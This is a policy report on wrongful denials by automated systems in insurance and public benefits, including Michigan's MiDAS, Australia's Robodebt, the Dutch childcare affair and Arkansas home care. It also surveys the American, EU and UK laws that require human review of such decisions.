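An insurer could find out much more clearly whether a new program causes wrong denials by introducing it in some randomly chosen regions six months before the others. Independent clinicians could then check a random sample of decisions from both groups. If wrong denials rose only where the program was in use, the program would be the likely cause. If they were equally common in both groups, patients would have good reason to complain about the insurer but less reason to blame the program.

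### Injury and property claims

Disputes over claims software began earlier in car insurance. Since the 1990s, insurers have used a program called Colossus to value injuries after accidents. An adjuster enters the injuries and treatment, and the program recommends a settlement range that includes compensation for pain. It rarely produces an outright denial, but a settlement below what the insurer owes under the policy is a partial denial.

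Each insurer adjusts the Colossus software to reflect its own past settlements. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published allegations by a former insurance manager that companies could lower the software's settlement recommendations by leaving out their most generous settlements. In 2010, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million after state regulators found that it had not adjusted the software consistently across its regions. Two people with the same whiplash injury could therefore get different offers depending on where they lived.

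Lemonade, an online company that insures homes and renters, drew criticism in May 2021 when it wrote on Twitter that its AI looked for signs of fraud in the videos customers record when they make a claim, and could pick up "non-verbal cues". Critics said this sounded like judging people's honesty by their faces. Lemonade deleted the posts, called the phrase a poor choice of words and said it used facial recognition only to catch people claiming under several identities. It also said it never let AI reject claims. But a year earlier, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Lemonade had told investors that its claims bot handled about a third of claims from start to finish, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention".

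## What automated benefits systems have shown

Public agencies have left a fuller record of their software's mistakes than insurers have, because auditors, courts and parliaments can demand an agency's files. Lawsuits and official inquiries have revealed how systems worked in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Arkansas. Agencies in the first three mostly used them to take back benefits people had already received, on the grounds that they had not been entitled to the money. A late denial like this can do more damage than an early one, because the person has often spent the money.

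### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Under state law, claimants commit fraud only if they mislead the agency on purpose. MiDAS could not judge intent, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, but it issued findings of fraud.

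The program compared benefit payments with the wages employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the program divided the quarter's wages equally among the 13 weeks. Someone who worked only in January and claimed benefits only in March therefore seemed to have received wages and benefits at the same time. The program then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. If she answered "I needed the money" to the second question, the program recorded fraud, even if she had answered no to the first. It also recorded fraud if she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

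Many people had little chance of replying. The program went back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who no longer received benefits and had no reason to check their online accounts. The email alerts didn't mention fraud, and the agency kept sending letters to addresses where earlier ones had been returned. The penalty was as much as four times the overpayment, and the agency could collect it from tax refunds and wages.

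One of the contractors had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought the consequences were too harsh.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using the program to decide fraud cases in August 2015, after claimants had sued. It then rechecked 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency gives the results separately for cases the program resolved and cases it passed to an investigator. The last row is calculated from the other two.

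| | Resolved by the program | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |

The better figure for MiDAS's error rate is the final one, 85%. Many accounts instead give 93%, which comes from the first 22,427 cases the agency reviewed, as reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Both are error rates for findings of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases it had overpaid people, but that they had not intended to cheat.

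The 41-point gap is weaker evidence for human involvement than it looks, because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. Cases in the second group also involved contact with the claimant, according to an earlier announcement, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). That group therefore probably included fewer people who had never replied, and the reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. Those cases alone would have raised the program's reversal rate, however skilled the investigators were.

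It is also unclear how many findings the program made entirely on its own. The table shows that it resolved 64% of the reviewed cases, but according to the court, the agency put the share of potentially "auto-adjudicated" findings, as an earlier group of plaintiffs used the term, at only about 14.8%. Staff could carry out almost any step, including the final decision, but they used the same decision trees as the program.

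This helps explain why investigators' cases were also wrong so often. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5% of them, and in 72% of those reversals the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. So in about a third of the staff-involved cases reviewed by then, staff had handled the case without correcting the averaging error.

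A reviewer who could phone claimants and judge their intentions would probably have prevented many of the false findings. In the interim report, 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached a claimant and learned something new. The program was wrong so often that even a mediocre reviewer would have removed more errors than she added. But a reviewer who had to treat silence as fraud, or averaged wages as proof, could have prevented few of them.

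Appeals did not reliably protect people either. Many learned of the finding only after the 30-day deadline had passed. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund the following June, before resolving his protest, and declared its own findings void in September.

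The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022, the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, which includes notice and a chance to respond before the government takes someone's property. A $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and about 3,000 were to share the settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

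### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia made a similar error, but averaged income over a year rather than a quarter. Its Income Compliance Program, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in various forms until late 2019, according to Services Australia, which pays the country's social security benefits. The program compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual earnings their employers had reported to the tax office.

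If the figures differed, the recipient had to go online and explain why. According to a description reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, if the recipient didn't reply or couldn't account for the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole period of employment the employer had given. If the fortnightly average exceeded the income a recipient could have without losing benefits, the system calculated an overpayment.

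Mia Tran is an invented student, and the benefit rules in this example are simplified. She earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total. Then she stops work to study, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
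|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Every number the government held about Tran was correct. The debt arose because the government assumed that she earned A$1,000 in fortnights when she earned nothing. The same method could understate a real debt. If she had earned all A$26,000 while on benefits and hidden it, she would have owed A$6,500, but averaging would still have produced a debt of A$5,850.

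Tran's pattern of work was common. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analyzed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme and found that almost no one in the data had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. He writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging is particularly unsuited to students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

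Having a person check the arithmetic would not have helped Tran, because the arithmetic was right. Staff had also used averaging in the earlier, manual version of the program. A better-informed official could have noticed that an annual total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight and asked the employer for payroll records. But the scheme saved money largely by leaving that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips that were several years old. It treated a weak reason for an inquiry as a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

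Appeals could correct individual debts but did not stop the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the government kept using it, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In November 2019, in a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was invalid. It later admitted in a class action that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts those debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

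The government withdrew the debts and promised to refund about A$751 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the income rules in social security law, as summarized in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Evidence from the commission led to a second settlement, for which the government announced a further A$475 million in September 2025.

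In June 2026, the Federal Court considered that settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The headnote calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and refers to ministers and public servants who failed to find out that it was unlawful. Reviewing individual debts would not have addressed these human failures, which occurred at a higher level.

### Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

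The Dutch tax authority kept officials involved in its decisions about childcare benefits but still wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back. Parents received the benefit in advance and later had to prove what they had spent on childcare. For years, the authority reclaimed the whole benefit if parents couldn't account for part of the cost.

Suppose a family received €9,000 toward a €10,000 childcare bill but could document only €9,700 in payments. Reducing the benefit in proportion would have meant repaying 3% of it, or €270. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the family owed the full €9,000, which could bankrupt it even if an official had checked every receipt and calculated everything correctly.

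From 2013, a software model scored applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials had no information about why an application had scored highly. An official who knew only that a family's application had a high score had a reason to look for mistakes in the paperwork, and under the all-or-nothing approach a small mistake was enough for the family to lose the whole benefit.

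It is difficult to say how much of the harm came from the model. The authority had used the all-or-nothing approach before 2013, and officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare. The model probably affected who was checked more than what happened to them afterwards. Reviewing applications one at a time would not have exposed the discrimination.

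Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required the authority to reclaim everything. The parliamentary inquiry, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. It had promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and by 2025 the authorities had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

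An independent reviewer with the power to reduce disproportionate demands could have prevented much of this harm. Judges were best placed to reduce such demands, but for years they thought the law did not allow it.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas's system is the closest of the four to an insurer's utilization review, because it determined how much care disabled people received. The state's Medicaid program pays for aides who help people at home with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. Nurses used to assess each person and set the number of hours using their own judgment. In 2016, the state began having nurses fill in a long questionnaire instead, and an algorithm used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

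*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), by Colin Lecher for The Verge, describes how an algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her had been reduced to entering data and could not explain or change the result.

Lecher also reports that one assessor recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. The answer was literally true but useless for judging what help the person needed. If nurses had still set the hours, they could have ignored that answer.

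A lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas also revealed a coding error in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Many other people lost hours while the software worked as intended. Whether those cuts were also mistakes depends on how much help the state owed them.

Of the four systems, this is the one where human review would most clearly have helped. Nurses had met the recipients, knew what care they had received before, and would have had good reason to question a cut of 24 hours for someone whose needs were unchanged. They needed only the authority to overrule the algorithm, which they could have done without understanding how it worked. The state had removed that authority because nurses' judgments could be subjective and give similar people different hours. It could instead have kept the algorithm as a check on inconsistency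 and required nurses to explain any departure from its result.

Without a usable explanation, recipients had little basis for an appeal. Dobbs could say that 32 hours were too few, but she could not identify the answer or line of code that had reduced her hours. Legal Aid needed a lawsuit and expert testimony to identify it. In 2018, a state judge barred Arkansas from using the system because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. This procedural ruling ended the cuts without deciding how many hours anyone should have had. The state later moved to a different assessment tool.

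### Distrust of other algorithms

Failures like these may affect how people react to unrelated software. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this question, with 3,724 participants, in government services including benefits and law enforcement. Participants learned about a failure by an algorithm or a person, then considered how another algorithm or person would perform. They generalized more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

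Longoni, Cian and Kyung attribute this to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. If a caseworker makes a mistake, people can put it down to her being careless or tired, and they don't expect the next caseworker to be the same. They are quicker to assume that a second program will share the first one's faults. The researchers distinguish this from a general aversion to algorithms, because it concerns what people infer from a failure rather than whether they already disliked algorithms.

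RAND's respondents showed a similar difference in how they reacted to unfair decisions by AI and by people. Evidence from real scandals is weaker. Robodebt may help explain Australians' low support for AI in social services in March 2020, but the researchers had no comparable answers from before the scandal, and people may have been wary of AI in welfare anyway.

It is reasonable to generalize somewhat from one system to another. The systems in Michigan and Australia both treated averaged earnings as actual earnings, so anyone who knew about one had good reason to look for the same rule in the other. But Arkansas's error with cerebral palsy is almost no evidence about whether an insurer's language model can find a mention of a dragging foot in a doctor's notes.

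People may also distrust software for failures it did not mainly cause. The officials who used averaging by hand would have sent Tran the same bill, but a reader who remembers Robodebt as a computer error could reasonably conclude that a person should have made the decisions. If Longoni, Cian and Kyung are right, officials who blame a computer for a rule they wrote also make the public more suspicious of other agencies' programs, including ones that work.

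## Laws that require a human to decide

Most of the new American laws on automated denials require a person to take part before a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. In some states a physician only has to approve the software's result, while in others she has to study the patient's records or use her own judgment. European data protection law also covers benefits, loans and other kinds of insurance, and a company can break it even if an employee signed the decision.

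Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so most American rules come from the states. As of April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to a KFF count reported by Digital Health Insights. Colorado passed its law in June.

### Which denials the laws cover

Almost all the state laws concern utilization review, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). They therefore apply if Joan Pratt's insurer decides that her scan isn't medically necessary, but may not apply if it refuses to pay because her policy excludes the scan, even if no person looked at the file.

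Laws that require a human to decide mostly still allow software to approve care. Colorado's law expressly allows AI to speed up approvals, and California's prohibits software only from denying, delaying or modifying care. Alabama's law, enacted in April 2026, is an exception. According to Mondaq, it requires a licensed health professional to make the determination, whatever the outcome.

Many patients fall outside the state laws. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally exempts these self-insured plans from state insurance rules, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans, according to KFF. If the warehouse where Pratt works self-insures, her state's law would probably not protect her, even though an insurer's name is on her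 card. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when software makes the decision.

Federal regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar Medicare Advantage insurers from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and require a health professional to review any denial on medical grounds. Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024) explains that an insurer may use AI to predict how long a patient will need care but may not rely solely on that prediction to end coverage. The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns this kind of use. In Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, federal rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make a managed care plan's denials, but do not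 mention AI.

Whether a law applies can also depend on the type of software. California's law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which would include a fixed list like Cigna's PxDx. Colorado's applies only to an "artificial intelligence system", so an insurer could argue that a fixed list is exempt. Arizona's law doesn't mention software, and its requirements apply to every denial on grounds of medical necessity.

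The table compares the main American laws as of early October 2026.

| Law | Person's role in a denial | Independent judgment required | Disclosure of AI use | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Health professional reviews it | No | No AI-specific duty | Yes |
| California SB 1120 | Physician or other competent professional decides after considering the patient's history | Not expressly | In the insurer's written policies | Since January 2025 |
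| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director reviews each denial | Yes | None | Since July 2026 |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not replace the health professional | Not expressly | To the state regulator | Since October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Software may not be the sole basis | Not expressly | To the regulator, doctors, patients and public | Since January 2026 |
| Texas SB 815 | Software may not make the denial "wholly or partly" | Not expressly | None | For plans issued or renewed since January 2026 |
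| Indiana HB 1271 | Person reads the medical record before the insurer pays a reduced rate | Not expressly | When AI is used in a denial or reduced payment | Enacted March 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed professional decides after reviewing the patient's history | Not expressly | Share of denials aided by AI, to the regulator | Since June 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides | Not expressly | None | Since July 2026 |
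| Utah SB 319 | Person who knows the condition, or consults a specialist, decides | Yes, with an exception | To the regulator, doctors, patients and public | From January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | Person conducts the review and a clinical peer participates | Software may not supersede the peer's judgment | None | From January 2027 |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | Licensed professional reviews and approves it | Not expressly | To regulators | From January 2027 |

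Indiana's rule concerns "downcoding", or paying a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. The reviewer can be any human employee or contractor. Indiana also prohibits doctors from using AI to submit a claim that no person has reviewed.

A broader bill in Florida, House Bill 527, would have prohibited insurers from using AI alone to decide whether to pay a claim. It passed the House but failed in the Senate, according to International Business Times UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*. Industry representatives had argued that AI made insurers more efficient and that insurers were legally responsible for their decisions whether or not they used it.

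### What the reviewer must do

The weakest requirement is that software must not be the only basis for a denial. Iowa, for example, allows AI to do the initial review of a prior authorization request but not to be the sole basis for refusing it on medical grounds. An insurer could argue that any human contribution, however brief, meets this requirement. Iowa also requires a qualified person to make the denial, but that person can still follow a program's recommendation without checking it.

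Comparing Oklahoma and Utah shows most clearly how review differs from independent judgment. Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would require a "qualified human professional" to review each AI decision before it becomes final. According to Mondaq, it would not require the professional to exercise independent judgment or stop her from relying on the program's output. If Pratt's physician read "criteria not met" and agreed, she would probably satisfy the bill. The bill had not passed by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

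The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the person who denies a request on medical grounds to exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The bill's sponsor wrote in Deseret News (2026) that it aimed to prevent denials that come from "automated screening or unchecked recommendations". Pratt's physician would therefore have to decide for herself whether the scan was necessary.

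However, the duty of independent judgment in the enacted text does not apply to a reviewer who doesn't know the patient's condition. She can consult a specialist who does, though she still cannot rely solely on anyone's recommendation. Legislators may have made this exception because she has to depend on the specialist, but the law does not require the specialist to judge independently either.

Arizona's law uses nearly the same words as Utah's, but it began as a ban. The version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) that passed the House prohibited the use of AI to deny claims. The final text instead requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, so an insurer can still have software recommend a denial. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) groups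 Arizona with three states that prohibited insurers from using AI to deny care, which fits the House version better than the law.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) requires a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues to decide by "reviewing and considering" the doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Washington has a similar list. An auditor can check whether a physician opened a chart much more easily than whether she judged the case independently, and she could open the chart and still agree with the program out of habit.

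An earlier version of the California bill would have required a physician to "supervise" AI tools that informed decisions. According to LexBlog, legislators removed the requirement over concerns that it was ambiguous. Supervision could have meant anything from checking every file to reading a monthly report.

Texas has the broadest prohibition. *S.B. No. 815* prohibits using an automated decision system to make a denial on medical grounds "wholly or partly", and its definition of such a system includes software that only makes suggestions or recommendations. On a strict reading, an insurer would break the law if a physician adopted a program's recommendation to deny, even if the physician had read the whole chart. On a narrower reading, the physician made the decision and the program only informed it. The law allows software for "administrative support", but it's unclear whether that includes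 summaries that select which medical facts the physician sees.

None of the California, Colorado, Texas or Utah laws requires reviewers to record their opinion before seeing the software's, or sets a minimum time for review. A physician could comply with Utah's wording by thinking carefully about a summary that didn't mention Pratt's foot.

### Disclosure, records and enforcement

Whether an insurer would have to tell Pratt that it used AI to deny her request depends on where she lives. Indiana requires insurers to disclose when they have used AI to deny a prior authorization request. Utah requires them to tell patients, doctors, the state and the public if they use AI in the review process, but an insurer could do this with a general notice that doesn't say whether it used AI in Pratt's case.

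In Washington, insurers must tell patients the credentials and specialty of the professional who oversaw a denial. They must also report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI aided. Depending on how insurers interpret "aided", that figure could include every denial for which software organized the records, or only those that software recommended.

California's law does little to inform patients about software, but it helps their doctors respond to denials by requiring the insurer to give them the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Pratt's doctor, for example, could call that person and mention the foot. In Maryland, insurers must report to the insurance commissioner whether AI was used in making a denial, according to Carroll (2025).

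Records matter because a signature proves little about a review. Arizona used to require the medical director to sign each denial of prior authorization, but dropped that rule in September 2025. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, insurers must still keep records that identify the medical director responsible. Those records make it clear whom to question about a denial, but they don't show what the director read before issuing it. Pennsylvania's proposed law would go further by requiring reviewers to document their assessments.

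Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* has some of the most detailed record-keeping requirements. An insurer's AI system must keep audit logs, and the insurer must tell regulators where in the process it uses AI, who reviews the results and whether a human must approve a denial. The law doesn't require the logs to record when a reviewer opened each document, though that detail could expose reviews done in name only.

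State insurance regulators do most of the enforcement. Texas's insurance commissioner can inspect an insurer's use of automated systems at any time. California's regulators can inspect the software and fine insurers, and a health plan that willfully breaks the state's law commits a crime. Regulators can also use older laws that don't mention AI. In one case KFF describes, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical needs. The administrator settled by setting up a fund to compensate patients.

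### Bills in Congress and the dispute over state laws

The Doctors Not AI Act (H.R. 10210) would reach many of the patients that state laws miss, because it would amend ERISA as well as the laws on individual and group insurance. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it on 1 September 2026. The bill would require a licensed professional to make medical-necessity denials and to review each patient's circumstances independently, according to the Office of Congressman Greg Landsman's *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (2026). It would also give patients a right to know if AI had played a role.

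*Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, an AI-assisted summary by Skeete, adds that the bill would bar a reviewer from presuming the AI's output was valid. This rule would address automation bias more directly than a ban on relying "solely" on software. The House sent the bill to three committees, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10210* (2026), and it had gone no further by early October.

Another bill, the Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act, would cover Medicare Advantage. The Office of Congressman Herb Conaway's *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (2026) explains that physicians would have to attest that they had used independent judgment and that AI had not dictated the denial. A hurried physician could sign the attestation as quickly as the denial. But according to LeadingAge, federal auditors could also examine denial data, software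 and employee practices. They could use this evidence to test the attestations.

The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, arguing that differing state rules make the US less competitive. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration later proposed national standards that would override "cumbersome" state laws. The proposal would let states keep enforcing general consumer protection laws, but KFF says it is unclear whether state rules on insurers' use of AI would survive.

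The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't nullify these laws by itself, but acknowledges that the threat of lawsuits puts pressure on states. Congress could preempt the laws, but congressional Republicans tried and failed in 2025 to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The issue does not divide neatly by party. Republican-led Texas passed its restriction 30 to 0 in the Senate and 116 to 13 in the House.

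Arizona's law may be harder to preempt than the others. It requires a medical director to use her own judgment whether a recommendation came from software or from a nurse, so a federal law aimed at state AI rules might not affect it.

### European and British rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies to fixed rules as well as AI, and to public agencies as well as companies. Losing a disability benefit or being refused payment for treatment would normally be significant enough.

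There are three exceptions. An organization can automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are stricter for health data, which an insurer can generally use in an automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

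German law makes an exception that, like the American laws, treats denials more strictly than approvals. An insurer can automate a decision that fully grants a customer's request, even if the decision uses health data. It can also automate some refusals when it applies binding rules on medical fees, but the customer can then ask for human intervention.

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a formality. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they come close to distinguishing human review from nominal review.

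The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

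The court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to follow the rules for automated decisions, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so neither would have to give the woman a useful explanation. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer loan when the score was too low, so in practice the score determined the outcome.

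The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells an insurer a score for each claim. If the insurer's staff nearly always deny claims that score below 40, the company that calculates the scores may be making automated decisions, even though an employee signs every denial letter. But the ruling concerned credit scores, and courts would have to decide how far it extends to insurance claims. A high rate of agreement between the staff and the scores would not settle the question, for the same reason that override rates are hard to interpret.

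Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI for uses the Act considers high-risk so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act also requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not require a person to decide every case.

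These rules cover AI that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim their benefits. They also cover AI used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The insurance category does not include claims, so if a private insurer used AI to deny Pratt's scan, the program might not count as high-risk. The Act excludes simple programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered the averaging at the center of Robodebt.

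The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The rules for benefits and insurance will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law making these changes took effect in July.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions if the organization informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, so a British insurer has more freedom to automate decisions on car damage claims than on medical claims.

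The British act also defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. The statute therefore distinguishes real review from nominal review, although ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. For social security, an older law allows a computer to make decisions on an official's behalf.

### One denial under three laws

Suppose an AI system writes a summary of Pratt's chart that doesn't mention her foot, and recommends a denial. A licensed physician who is qualified to assess back pain looks at the summary for six seconds, opens nothing else and approves the denial. Assume that three laws are in force and that each applies to Pratt's policy in turn.

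The denial broke California's law. The physician had to review and consider the doctor's recommendation, Pratt's medical history and her individual circumstances, but the physician saw only what the software had selected. Because the summary omitted the most important symptom, the insurer would have a weak argument that it covered all three. The insurer would have broken the law even if Pratt's foot had been fine and the denial correct, because the physician still would not have considered her history.

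The denial might well be legal under Colorado's law. An insurer can't issue a denial "solely on the output" of AI without review and approval by a qualified professional, and this physician could say she reviewed and approved it. A regulator could cite the law's opening declaration, which calls for "meaningful human oversight", to argue that six seconds was not a review, but the word "meaningful" isn't in the binding clause. The law also requires someone to review the policy's terms of coverage, so the insurer would have a clearer problem if no one had.

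The Colorado bill's sponsors described this protection in stronger terms. In EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*, one sponsor said the law "ensures that a real person is involved" in these decisions, and the joint release said a qualified human must make the final decision to deny after review. Pratt's denial would fit the first description and arguably the second.

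The denial would probably break the GDPR. A six-second glance at a summary is unlikely to count as real human involvement, so the decision would be solely automated despite the signature. Because the software used Pratt's health data, the insurer would generally need her explicit consent or a suitable law allowing the processing. With either, automating the denial could be legal if the insurer had proper safeguards. If Pratt had consented, for instance, she could ask for a person to intervene and tell that person about her foot.

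Pratt would struggle to prove any of these violations, because her letter would show only that a physician had made the decision. A regulator with access to the insurer's logs might be able to show that the physician never opened the chart.

### Effects on denials and appeals

KFF's review of the state and federal rules cites no evaluation of whether they have changed the number of denials or appeals, or the accuracy of decisions. Most of the state laws are too new to evaluate well. California's has been in force since January 2025, but Arizona's, Iowa's and Washington's took effect only in the summer of 2026, and Colorado's, Georgia's and Utah's will take effect in January 2027.

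One way to study these laws is to compare ordinary insurance policies with self-insured employers' plans, which are generally exempt. The same insurer often processes claims for both in the same state. Suppose an insurer denied 8% of requests under both before the law, and afterwards denied 6% under ordinary policies and 7% under self-insured plans. The law's estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point in the denial rate, which is the two-point fall under ordinary policies minus the one-point fall under self-insured plans.

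That estimate would be too low if the insurer changed its process for everyone to avoid running two systems. It also wouldn't show whether the avoided denials had been wrong, because a reviewer who approves everything would reduce denials too. Only an independent audit of sampled decisions could show that.

Some of the new laws will produce useful data. Utah's insurers must publish how many requests they deny, how many decisions patients or doctors appeal, and the outcomes of those appeals. California's regulator must report on health plans' compliance with SB 1120 as part of its periodic inspections, which could at least show whether physicians are reading the records the law requires them to consider.

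## Whether public preference justifies requiring a human

In most polls, people want a person to make the final decision in cases like Joan Pratt's, and several American states now require this for some health insurance denials. But wanting a procedure doesn't by itself entitle people to it, and a person who reviews badly can make decisions worse. The case for a requirement depends on how much the public's preference should count and whether there are other good reasons to involve a person.

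### The argument from preference

The simplest argument for a requirement has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people want a person to decide before an insurer or public agency turns them down.
2. People who have little choice about a procedure are entitled to the one most of them prefer.
3. Insurers and agencies should therefore have a person decide every denial.

The polls broadly support the first premise, although few asked about insurance claims. The second premise is harder to defend. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020), a law review article that rejects such a right, gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning program to find defective water pipes. In 2018, the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Some residents presumably kept defective pipes as a result.

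Huq suggests that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how people deal with officials. Even an aesthetic preference is worth satisfying when the drawbacks are small, but it can't justify many wrong decisions.

Broad support carries weight in lawmaking. Shany (2023) lists it, along with moral claims and analysis of the problem, among the ways lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights, and applies these criteria to the right to a human decision. The criteria mostly describe how people have argued for rights in the past, so they don't show that support alone is enough to justify a new one.

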